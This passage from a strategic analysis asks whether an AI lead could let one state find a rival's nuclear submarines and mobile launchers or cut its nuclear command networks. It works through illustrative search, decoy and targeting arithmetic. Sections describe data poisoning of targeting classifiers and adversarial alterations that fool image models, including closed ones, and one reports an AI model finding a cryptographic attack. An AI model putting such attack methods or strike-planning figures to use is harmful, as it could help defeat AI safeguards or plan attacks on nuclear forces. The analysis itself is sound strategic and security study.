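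Stefanick describes the contest in a bastion as two searches running at the same time. The hunter looks for the missile submarine while the laggard looks for the hunter. If the laggard finds hunters at rate *a*, and a hunter finds the missile submarine at rate *b*, the laggard wins the race with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the laggard lays enough sensors to make *a* three times *b*, it has a 75 per cent chance of finding the hunter first. Sensors near home are relatively easy to install, can run on cables from the shore and can use active sonar freely, since nobody needs to hide them. A missile submarine captain who suspects a follower can also steer past friendly sensors to draw it into their range, a tactic Cold War analysts called delousing.

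At sea, AI is most useful to the laggard for sorting the constant stream of contacts from seabed microphones, patrol aircraft and drones to find any small, quiet vehicle that doesn't belong in the area. An AI six months behind the best may miss some that the best would catch. But it has years of recordings from the same waters to learn from, and its mistakes do little harm because the laggard can send a helicopter to check.

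Making submarines quieter is slower work. It depends on skilled technicians who can build, mount and maintain machinery to very fine tolerances. AI might improve the designs, but refitting a fleet takes shipyard time. Further quieting also helps less once a boat is quieter than the sea around it. China has the most to gain, since US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that Chinese missile submarines were noisier than Russian attack boats. Even so, a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that American forces could not count on finding the Chinese boats when a crisis began.

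### Will submarines stay hidden?

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others disagree. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University's National Security College, argues that the task of countering new detection methods may prove "insuperable". A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, says that networks of intelligent machines combining radar satellites with new magnetic sensors will make even the quietest submarine harder to hide. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, who works at the same university, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

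China is already building part of such a network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. Some Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute reply that this would take many interconnected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on what each submarine sounds like. A figure for one well-covered sea is also of little use for estimating submarines' chance of survival in the middle of the Atlantic.

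Given today's technology, Stefanick and Sanchez have a stronger case than the optimists about detection. They examined the sensors one by one, and the optimists have not shown that any sensor can find a slow, deep submarine at long range.

An AI lead weakens only part of that case. Background noise, murky water and the weakness of magnetic fields would remain even if the leader were ten years ahead. But Stefanick also assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors in parallel, and Pimpale himself points out that a large lead would break that assumption. A 20-year forecast also assumes that research continues at roughly its usual pace. At ten times that pace, the leader could do 20 years of sensor research in two, but a lead of a few months would be too short for that. Stefanick's conclusion would be much less secure if the leader were many years ahead of a rival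 that had stopped adapting.

### Finding trucks from space

Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, when the failed hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers took up hundreds of strike sorties, according to Breaking Defense. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, argues that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

Trucks are easier to find than submarines because they are large objects in the open air. Radar satellites can image them at night and through cloud, and commercial ones can show details as small as 25 centimetres. Radar satellites normally view the ground at an angle, so mountains cast radar shadows in which a truck can hide. Optical satellites can look straight down into a valley, but only by day and in clear weather.

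Recognising a launcher in these images is the kind of task AI is very good at, and a better model would have a real advantage. It would also need to be extremely reliable. If a country has five million lorries and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a launcher, it reports 500 launchers that don't exist, whereas China has 132 real ones that carry ICBMs.

The interval between satellite passes matters as much as the quality of the pictures. According to Pimpale, a radar satellite now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. Launcher crews who know the timetable can park under a roof during each pass and drive in between. The leader can shorten the gaps with more satellites, or launch dummy satellites that force the crews to hide more often. If coverage became continuous, the crews would have no safe time to move.

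*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated what such coverage would take. MacDonald designed a set of radar satellite constellations and used repeated random simulations to estimate how often each would detect mobile launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position, and how many warheads it would need to cover the uncertain area. He considered attacks on a nuclear opponent about as strong as the attacker and on a weaker one. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that the laggard could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

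AI could lower MacDonald's cost estimate. Pimpale expects it to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, which would bring the price down to tens of billions. The United States already plans to launch the first satellites of a truck-tracking constellation in 2028. MacDonald's argument about countermeasures is stronger than his argument about cost, because cheaper satellites still couldn't see through roofs.

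Even if the launchers had no roofs to hide under, tracking all of them at once would be much harder than finding them one at a time. Suppose the leader can follow a launcher for 24 hours on average before losing it in a tunnel or a traffic jam, and needs two hours to find it again. Each launcher would be missing for 2 hours in every 26, or about 8 per cent of the time. Out of 132 launchers, about ten would be missing at any given moment, and the chance that none was missing would be roughly one in 39,000. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the leader would have to find each lost launcher within about 34 seconds.

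Better AI could help the leader lose track of mobile launchers less often and find them again sooner, so the AI lead matters, especially to a leader that wants only to limit the damage.

### How much ground must the leader strike?

The formula π(*vt*)² also applies to trucks, which move much faster than submarines but mostly have to stay on roads. If a truck can follow only one road, with no junctions, it must be somewhere on a stretch of length 2*vt*, so halving the gap halves the stretch instead of quartering an area.

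For illustration, the table assumes a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead that destroys any truck within three kilometres. The time runs from the last sighting until the warhead arrives.

| Time | Possible area on open ground | Warheads to cover it, at least | Warheads to cover a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
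| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 178 | 14 |

A real road network falls between the last two columns, since every junction adds another stretch to hit.

Even with perfect tracking, a missile from a submarine close offshore would need up to ten minutes to arrive, during which a launcher can move. With a ten-minute delay, the leader would need about 400 warheads for China's 132 launchers on single roads. It would need 924 with a 30-minute delay and 1,848 with an hour's delay, which is more than the United States has on missiles and at bomber bases, and would leave none for the silos. AI can shorten the time between a sighting and a launch order, but the flight time depends on where the missiles start. A missile that could be redirected in flight would help more than a faster decision.

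A leader that didn't know where the trucks were could not destroy them by bombarding the whole country. On the same assumptions, all 1,770 of those American warheads would cover about 50,000 square kilometres, half a per cent of China. A leader with warheads to spare therefore needs only a rough location for each truck. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, took a similar view of the DF-31, one of China's mobile ICBMs. He doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could track the missiles persistently, but he would not call their survival guaranteed, given the size of the US arsenal.

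### Tunnels and covers

A laggard can hide trucks from radar by covering roads with metal mesh, which blocks the waves just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door does. Optical satellites can see through mesh, so the laggard would add opaque fabric. Pimpale thinks the laggard could do both within months. The leader might then build satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust drifting out from under the cover, though nobody has built any sensitive enough to find a single truck. The laggard could respond by sealing and ventilating the covered roads, or by using electric trucks.

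Each step costs the laggard more. Pimpale argues that the laggard would end up with an expensive system of fixed shelters, losing the advantage of cheap missiles that can go anywhere. The geometry supports part of his argument, because mesh hides a truck but doesn't protect it from a blast, and the tunnel itself is easy to see. Under the table's assumptions, about 80 warheads could destroy everything inside 300 miles of covered road, wherever the trucks were.

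The laggard would do better to scatter thousands of short covers along ordinary roads and to use existing bridges, warehouses and road tunnels. A truck that disappears under one roof might still be there, or might have left under cloud or in a line of similar vehicles. The leader would have to watch every exit or strike every roof the truck could have reached. Decoy trucks would make this harder. Mesh over public roads also blocks phone signals and satellite navigation, so a government would probably accept it only in a crisis.

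Most of the laggard's ways of hiding predate modern AI.

| What the laggard does | What it protects | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses routes at random | Submarines and trucks | No, though AI can check them for accidental habits |
| Moves between satellite passes | Trucks | No for a few known satellites; AI helps with hundreds, or with disguised ones |
| Puts up covers and digs tunnels | Trucks | No |
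| Patrols in defended home waters | Submarines | No |
| Makes machinery quieter | Submarines | No, but AI may speed up the design work |
| Detects drones that follow its boats | Submarines | Yes, once there are too many contacts for people to sort |

A laggard therefore needs advanced AI more to check whether its forces can be found than to hide them. It can have its own AI search for them using satellite pictures and underwater recordings like the leader's, then change whatever reveals a launcher or submarine. With an AI a few months behind the leader's, it would probably find most of the weaknesses the leader could exploit, whereas a state with no such AI might not learn of them until it was attacked.

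## Can AI-aided deception defeat a more capable searcher?

The laggard can hide its launchers and submarines, and it can also confuse the leader's sensors with decoys. Edward Geist works at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI may help the side that spreads confusion more than the side that searches. Fearon draws on the book for his doubts about combining sensor data.

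Geist argues against a prediction that American officers have made since the Gulf War. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, expected that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, quotes Geist's reply that new military computers keep disappointing their owners for reasons in the theory of computing that better technology won't remove.

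### Fog-of-war machines

Geist calls software that plans deception automatically a "fog-of-war machine." According to another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, it would combine faked radio signals, altered images, objects built to trick recognition software, and false data fed to the enemy in real time.

Armies have always tried to fool each other, but rarely systematically. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) quotes a description of the British planners who convinced Germany in 1944 that the Allies would land near Calais, not in Normandy, as working like college students on a hoax. Commanders have also been reluctant to commit troops and equipment to tricks that might fail. Software could test thousands of tricks against simulated sensors before commanders commit forces to any of them.

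The Calais deception made Germany believe something false. Geist and Blumenthal are more interested in deception that leaves an enemy unsure what to believe, which is easier and, for a nuclear laggard, safer. A leader that needs near-certainty before it attacks will hold back if it has doubts. But if the laggard deceives too well, the leader might find 100 decoys, mistake them for the whole missile force, and strike. The laggard therefore does best if the leader knows there are decoys but can't tell which objects they are.

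Doubt can also make a crisis worse. Geist and Blumenthal expect states to feel less secure when they cannot tell what a rival is hiding, and to distrust even honest attempts at openness. A US special operations leader gave a similar warning in August 2026, reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker 2026).

### How much a sighting is worth

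Geist's argument from uncertainty starts with the leader's data, some of which will be wrong, perhaps because an enemy planted it or a sensor is faulty. To use the data, an analyst needs a theory of which reports to trust. Lin points out that more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply that theory. If the theory is wrong, a more powerful computer will still reach the wrong answer.

One of the book's appendices treats camouflage and deception in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In its simplest form the rule is

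odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if real ÷ chance of the evidence if fake).

Suppose the laggard has 100 real launchers and 1,000 decoys, so the odds that any given object is real start at 1 to 10. The leader's software flags 95 per cent of real launchers and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of decoys, so a flag multiplies those odds by 9.5. They rise to 0.95 to 1, or a 49 per cent chance that the object is real.

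The laggard can lower the starting odds in the formula by adding decoys, and push the ratio towards one by improving them. When the ratio is one, real launchers and decoys produce the evidence equally often, so no AI can use it to tell them apart. The laggard can also make its real forces look fake. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding the telltale flaws of AI-generated signals to genuine radio traffic, so that software built to reject fakes would throw out real messages.

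### 100 launchers and 1,000 decoys

The table shows what happens when one side improves. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published error rates for real launchers and decoys.

| | Decoys mistaken for launchers | Objects flagged | Chance a flagged object is real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 195 | 49% | 5 |
| Laggard builds better decoys | 50% | 595 | 16% | 5 |
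| Leader gets better AI | 1% | 105 | 90% | 5 |

Better AI greatly reduces the number of warheads the attack needs. If each flagged truck takes three warheads, as in the earlier example of a truck on a single road with a ten-minute delay, the leader needs 315 warheads in the bottom row. In the middle row it needs 1,785, slightly more than the United States has on missiles and at bomber bases.

But the software misses five launchers in every row. With the better AI, those five are among the 995 objects it rejected. A leader that must destroy every launcher would have to strike almost every object, unless it can make the software less strict.

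Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and its operators choose the score above which it flags an object. A lower threshold flags more launchers but also more decoys. Assume that the scores of launchers and of decoys follow two bell curves of equal width, and let *d* be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. At the starting point, *d* is 2.9. Better decoys cut it to 1.6, and better AI raises it to 4.0.

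To be 95 per cent sure of flagging all 100 launchers, the leader would have to flag about 740 objects at the starting point, 1,050 with the better decoys and 350 with the better AI. The better AI roughly halves the number of objects flagged, but the leader would still be firing nuclear weapons at about 250 decoys. To be equally sure while flagging only ten decoys, it would need a *d* of about 5.6, nearly twice the starting value.

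These changes are hard to convert into months of AI lead. Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubled every 5.5 months. If errors on decoys halved at the same pace, cutting them tenfold would take about 18 months, and decoys that raised them fivefold would cancel about 13 months of lead. No evidence shows that errors fall at that pace. They might fall much faster against inflatable trucks, and they would not fall at all against a perfect copy.

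A laggard can make perfect decoys without AI, such as real launchers with no missiles inside. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, with dummies designed to be indistinguishable from the missiles. The Soviet Union would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting all 200 missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. China's new silo fields may have a similar effect, whatever their purpose. If only 100 or so of the 320 silos hold missiles and the leader cannot tell which, it has to strike all 320.

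Cost limits how many decoys the laggard can build. If the leader fires one warhead at each flagged object, the laggard must build ten decoys to waste one warhead in the starting case, two if it uses the better decoys, and 100 if the leader has the better AI. Even 100 may be worth the money if each is little more than an old lorry with a metal tube on the back, but a good AI would reject such decoys most easily. Pimpale expects AI's savings on hardware to favour the leader, because states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. This is a serious problem for a laggard with no AI industry, but one with near-frontier AI would get much of the same saving on its decoys.

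### Is tracking too hard for any computer?

Geist also argues that some calculations a searcher needs are too hard for any computer. Suppose two satellites photograph the same ten trucks a few minutes apart. To work out where each truck went, the searcher must match every truck in one picture to a truck in the other, and there are 3.6 million ways to do it. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion.

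A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility, but matching three or more is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts believe no such method exists. Emami (2018), in *Machine Learning Methods for Solving Assignment Problems in Multi-Target Tracking*, explains that matching sensor reports to many moving targets is a problem of this kind. It would be NP-hard for a superintelligent AI too.

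The result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns the worst case. *Random multi-index matching problems* notes that a problem can be NP-hard even though typical examples are easy. Lin raises the same objection to Geist.

Approximate answers, which already weakened Fearon's version of the argument, are routine in engineering. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023) describes a method that drops some of the problem's constraints until only two lists remain to match, solves that, and then repeats. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with

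(*L* − 1) × *C* × *N*³,

where *L* is the number of lists, *N* the number of objects in each and *C* the range of the scores used to compare them. With ten lists of 1,100 objects and a *C* of 1,000, that is about 12 trillion steps, a small job for a data centre.

A nearly optimal match can still misplace one truck, which matters to a leader that must destroy them all. The laggard may also try to create hard cases, for example by having identical trucks meet at junctions and leave in different directions. Geist and Blumenthal think a fog-of-war machine could exploit the shortcuts that tracking software takes, but the laggard would have to know or guess what those shortcuts are.

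The leader's real limit is missing information. If two identical trucks enter a tunnel and come out an hour later, even the best possible match may be wrong, because nothing in the pictures shows which is which, and a faster computer can't change that. Geist's argument from uncertainty is therefore much stronger than the one from computing, and it would hold even if someone found a fast method for every matching problem.

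### False signals

AI can also produce the signals that a decoy needs to be convincing. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes generative AI that makes "ghost" radar, sound, heat and radio signatures meant for other machines to detect. One technique trains a generator, which makes fakes, against a discriminator, which tries to spot them, so that both improve. The laggard has an advantage here because it can record its own launchers from every angle, while the leader has only what its sensors have recorded.

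The leader's discriminator may be better than the one the laggard trained against. If the leader is six months ahead, it might notice a flaw in the heat pattern that the laggard's software missed. The laggard can fix such a flaw once it knows about it, but the leader has a strong incentive to keep the discovery secret.

At sea, a drone could play the recorded noise of a missile submarine. The real boats are so quiet that the drone would not need to be loud, although reproducing the lowest notes of their machinery requires a large loudspeaker. A searcher who gets close can expose a small drone, because it returns a weak echo and barely disturbs the magnetic field, but by then the decoy has used up some of the searcher's time. A faithful recording also gives the leader a sample of the submarine's noise to train on. The laggard would do better to play altered versions and run its real boats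 so that they sound like some of those versions.

Chinese researchers are working both on deception and on ways to defeat it. Defense One (2025) reports a 2024 Chinese study on how underwater drones attacking a surface ship could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys. In 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its training.

### Corrupted data and altered vehicles

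Data poisoning means putting bad examples into an AI's training data, which does not always require hacking. The leader has to learn what the laggard's launchers look like, and most of its examples come from launchers that the laggard allowed it to see. If every launcher on parade and in exercises carries the same large equipment box behind the cab, the leader's software may come to rely on the box to identify launchers. In a crisis, the laggard moves the boxes to decoys.

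The leader can guard against this by covering up parts of its training pictures, or by adding artificial pictures of launchers without the box. It has to think of the box first, which a better AI would help it do. Texas National Security Review's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US government to detect whether someone has trained a model on poisoned data.

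Another method is to change an object slightly so that software misidentifies it. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle that a Google image classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military now teaches troops to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI will misidentify the vehicles.

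Image recognition has improved enormously since the turtle, but resistance to deliberate tampering has improved much less. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on small pictures of ten kinds of object. The best classifiers are right almost every time on untouched pictures, but the best one trained for the paper was right 74 per cent of the time after an attacker made tiny changes to the pixels. The paper predicted that larger models would level off at about 90 per cent. People would do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

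In that test the attacker could examine the classifier's inner workings. The laggard usually can't, but it may not need to. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) altered pictures using models they could inspect, then showed them to closed models. Three of OpenAI's leading models of the time described the pictures as showing something else in more than 90 per cent of attempts. A laggard could use open-weight models to design altered pictures in the same way.

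These experiments overstate what the laggard could achieve against a satellite. The researchers changed pixels directly, while the laggard would have to alter a physical launcher and could not control the light or the angle. At a resolution of 25 centimetres, a 20-metre launcher is only about 80 pixels long, so fine patterns blur. Paint that confuses a camera does not affect radar. The models tested are also one to two years old. Still, the results suggest that a leader shouldn't assume a generally smarter model will be hard to fool.

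### RAND's view of hiding and finding

The most detailed recent study of this contest is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published in January 2026. One of the four competitions is hiding versus finding. Burdette and his colleagues doubt that AI will lift the fog of war, and they advise the US military to use AI for deception.

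According to the summary in ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a fog-of-war machine would direct swarms of decoys, move troops when satellites aren't overhead, fake radio traffic, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. It would aim to create as much confusion as possible within a budget.

Geist is one of the seven authors, so the study does not independently support his book. The study also assumes that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI. This assumption fits the United States and China as long as they stay within about a year of each other, but the study therefore cannot show how deception would fare against a searcher many years ahead.

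RAND's analysis is mainly about conventional war. Hiding forces may help a nuclear laggard more than it helps an army, because a laggard that hides five launchers out of 100 may still deter an attack, whereas an army that hides half its tanks may still lose the battle. But a nuclear leader also has more time to see through a trick. It can watch the same garages for years before it has to decide whether to attack, while armies at war have only days or weeks.

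### How a better searcher could see through it

The best reply to Geist is that a decoy has to fool every kind of sensor at once. A plywood launcher may look real in a photograph, but it has no hot engine and reflects radar differently from steel. Lin's review quotes the strategist Paul Bracken, who thinks AI will combine many kinds of sensor so well that the long-promised era of complete awareness has arrived. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, worries that widespread sensors and data analysis are making missiles and submarines vulnerable.

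The bell-curve model shows how powerful this could be. If *n* sensors make unrelated errors and each separates launchers from decoys by *d*, together they separate them by

*d* × √*n*.

Four sensors are enough to raise the starting value of 2.9 to 5.6. The leader could then be 95 per cent sure of hitting all 100 launchers while wasting strikes on only about ten decoys. It would need 12 such sensors against the better decoys.

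The formula fails if the sensors make the same mistakes. A spare truck with a real engine and a steel tube will fool the camera, the heat sensor and the radar together. If the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of *r*, the separation becomes

*d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

With *r* at 0.5, it never rises above 4.1 no matter how many sensors the leader adds, and the leader still has to strike about 300 objects. The laggard should therefore spend its money on decoys that match the real targets in every respect, even if it can afford fewer of them.

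Long observation also favours the leader. Real launchers need armed guards, maintenance and occasional visits from warhead convoys. If nobody guards a decoy on public holidays, an AI that has watched it for three years will identify it as a decoy. The laggard can make those years of observation useless by driving launchers and decoys into the same tunnel and sending them out in random order. It can also keep its best decoys in storage until a crisis, so that the leader has only days to learn to recognise them, but then it can't know how well they work against the leader's real sensors.

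Human sources are harder to counter. An engineer who sold the decoy design could make all 1,000 decoys useless at once, and the laggard might not find out. A spy with a list of launcher positions would let the leader target the launchers without having to tell them from decoys, at least until the launchers moved. But the laggard can also use double agents to deceive the leader. In 1944 Germany trusted agents in Britain who were working for the British, and their reports helped convince it that the main Allied landing would be at Calais.

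Better AI might also let the leader predict how the laggard deceives. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will be able to work out secrets from unprotected information. One of their interviewees, the former White House official Anne Neuberger, warned that American forces have patterns an enemy's AI could find. A laggard's crews might, for example, always put decoys near good roads to avoid mud. The laggard can remove such a pattern by choosing sites at random or by finding the pattern before the leader does, as it would with its submarine patrols. The leader would probably have little left to exploit if its lead is a few months, but could have a great deal if its lead is many years.

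### Planning further ahead

Deception can also help the leading state attack. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian bombers, Ukraine hid its drones in lorry trailers, as Singer (2025) recounts in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*.

Pruet and colleagues explain when the side with better AI would gain most from deception. They define a system's planning horizon as how many decisions ahead it can reliably judge consequences. A trap is a move that looks attractive to anyone who doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the leader can plan ten decisions ahead and the laggard six. A trap whose harm becomes clear only after eight decisions will catch the laggard but not the leader. Both can see a trap if the harm is four decisions away, and neither can if it is 15 away.

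The leader might, for example, let the laggard discover that the leader's radar satellites leave a 20-minute gap every morning. The laggard's AI then schedules launcher movements in the gap, but the leader is watching with disguised satellites. After a few months it knows which garages the launchers use and can pick out the decoys, because the laggard never moved them during the gap.

How often the leader could do this depends on how AI improves. If planning improves gradually, a lead of a few months lets the leader plan perhaps a step or two further ahead, so there are few traps that the leader can plan but the laggard cannot see. If planning improves in jumps, the leader may suddenly have a class of traps that the laggard cannot see. Extra computing power could have the same effect by letting the leader explore more possibilities with a model no better than the laggard's. But noisy information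 limits how far ahead either side can plan, so the laggard's decoys and false signals shorten the leader's planning horizon.

The laggard can escape some traps without detecting them. If it moves its decoys and launchers on the same random schedule, both during and outside the gap in satellite coverage, the leader learns much less from watching. But the laggard would have to send crews out in empty trucks every night for years to guard against a satellite it has no evidence exists.

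## Would a short lead count for more in attacks on command networks?

Even if the leading state cannot find every submarine and missile truck, it might stop the order to fire from reaching them. Nuclear command networks depend on software, where a lead of a few months could matter most.

AI can speed up software research more than work that needs sea trials or flight tests. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how, in July 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. It took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, after experts had examined HAWK for two years. Anthropic had already shown that the model could find and exploit ordinary software flaws by itself.

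A software attack also needs no factory or launch pad that a satellite could photograph. But a flaw is useful only until the other side repairs it, which can happen quickly. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com. Withdrawing it was easy because nobody was using it yet.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network. pimpale agrees that AI would help most directly with hacking, but considers it the hardest to guarantee of the ways to slow a launch.

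### Many paths for one order

According to Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, a command network has to detect an attack, bring the president and senior advisers together, send their decision to the forces in a form that crews can verify, and keep control of the forces that survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American network consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Lalwani's figure is "more than 150", so the counting methods evidently differ.

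Many of these systems do the same job by different means. Orders can travel by cable, satellite, or radio on several frequencies. The US Navy's E-6B aircraft relay orders to missile submarines and serve as flying command posts. Their crews can launch ICBMs while airborne, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* explains. Ground radar cannot track these aircraft from far away because of the Earth's curvature. Other commanders work in bunkers too deep for most weapons to reach.

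Militaries also keep much of the network off the internet, and parts of it may not be digital. Isolation helps but is not always enough, since the Stuxnet worm infected computers that were kept offline. Winter-Levy adds that the channels run different software, so a flaw in one may not exist in the others. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of five channels. If all five share a flaw, and an attack on it works on all of them or none, the chance of cutting all five is also 90 per cent. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance drops to 59 per cent, or to 35 per cent with ten channels.

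### How long would the network have to stay down?

Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to carry out the rest of a disarming strike. Similarly, according to Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, American planners during the Cold War thought a Soviet attack on communications would make the American response "ragged" and less devastating, but did not expect it to prevent one.

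The time the leader needs depends on what it still has to find. In the earlier illustration of tracking from space, the leader had lost track of about ten of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers at any moment, and took two hours on average to find each one again. Suppose the leader destroys the other 122 in its opening salvo and hunts the last ten while the command network is down. The table uses the random-search formula from the hunt for submarines and assumes that the leader destroys each launcher as soon as it finds it.

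| Time the network is down | Launchers still missing, on average | Chance that the leader has found all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.2 | almost none |
| 1 hour | 6.1 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | 60% |
| 12 hours | 0.02 | 98% |

For a 95 per cent chance, the network would have to stay down for about ten and a half hours. A much shorter delay is useful against silos, because the leader only needs its warheads to land before the missiles leave, which is why pimpale considers even 15 to 30 minutes significant. Half a day achieves little against submarines. The drone in the earlier example needed a month to sweep the area that a slow submarine could reach in a day, and the laggard's engineers could use that month to restore one radio link.

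Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that because damage to command networks would be temporary, the leading state would also have to attack its rival's weapons physically or overthrow its government. pimpale thinks cutting communications might prevent retaliation altogether today, but probably not if the rival prepares. Cheap projects such as laying more buried cables could quickly remove this weakness.

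### Retaliation without an order

Some states have also planned what their forces should do if no order arrives. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, they open the letter, which may tell them to retaliate. The commander would presumably count silence from London as evidence of such a strike, so an attack on communications could make them more likely to open the letter.

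The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national leadership, while pimpale says it passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide for themselves. The second account is more convincing because pimpale cites an interview with Danilevich, a retired Soviet officer, who said that planners briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great. Russia reportedly still operates Perimeter, and in either version, cutting off the leadership in Moscow would not be enough to stop retaliation.

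The effect of cutting a command network depends mostly on what crews may do when they lose contact. Crews that cannot fire without an order are disarmed for as long as the network stays cut, but cutting it achieves much less if they already have the authority to fire. A lagging state that stops trusting its network can give crews that authority in advance, without any AI, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake or on their own initiative.

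Of the three largest nuclear powers, China may be the most vulnerable to an attack on its command network. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, so more orders have to get through before anyone can launch, and Xi Jinping's distrust of his officers makes him less likely to give them launch authority in advance. Earlier American presidents delegated some of their launch authority, though the details are secret. Neither China nor the United States has published a procedure for transferring command if its leaders die.

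### Who finds the flaws first?

The laggard has a large advantage in the search for flaws because it owns the network. It can give its AI all the source code, wiring diagrams and maintenance records, and let the AI search for months without having to hide. The leader has to steal this material or infer its contents from outside the network.

A simple model compares this advantage with the leader's better AI. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and any AI with full access finds the easiest ones first. The laggard's AI finds *D* of them and the laggard fixes those. The leader's AI could find *A*, but the leader has obtained only a share *s* of the code. It can then expect to have

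*s* × (*A* − *D*)

usable flaws. If *A* is 90, *D* is 80 and *s* is a fifth, the leader has two. Those two might open one channel, but the leader needs a way into every channel that could carry the order.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the same contest, described earlier, assumed that both sides find flaws at random. Ranking the flaws by difficulty makes the gap between the two AIs matter more. If the AIs are equally good, the leader has no flaws to exploit. If the leader's AI suddenly becomes able to recognise a kind of flaw that the laggard's cannot, all flaws of that kind stay open until the laggard catches up. A state relying on open-weight models would take six to seven months to catch up, by the latest estimate.

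In an August 2026 open letter, AI and technology companies said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, but that they expected it to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both could be true of a command network, where the laggard may repair hundreds of flaws and still miss the one the leader uses.

### Slow repairs

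Finding a flaw in a military system can be much quicker than fixing it, because the military may have to test the fix for months and then take an aircraft or a submarine out of service to install it.

American equipment suggests that command networks change slowly. The Navy received its first E-6 aircraft in 1989 and is upgrading them to last until 2038, according to the Congressional Research Service. The planned replacement will only relay orders to submarines, so the Air Force needs another aircraft to serve as a flying command post. Congress withheld some Air Force money until it received a plan for buying one, the Congressional Research Service notes in a later edition of its report. Government auditors found that new satellite terminals for bombers had been delayed by several years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Russia and China publish much less about their networks, so it is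 unclear whether their repairs are faster or slower.

Slow repairs can make a short lead last longer. Suppose the leader finds a flaw today and needs three months to prepare to use it, and the laggard's AI finds the same flaw in six months. If the laggard fixes it within a week, the leader can use it for about three months. If the fix requires new hardware that takes four years to install, the leader could use it for more than four years.

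The laggard is worst off when it doesn't know about a flaw, because its operators can disconnect a system they know is weak, watch it for intruders or send orders another way. Old equipment is not always easier to attack. pimpale thinks the old software in command networks almost certainly contains flaws, but a machine with very little software gives an AI little to search.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

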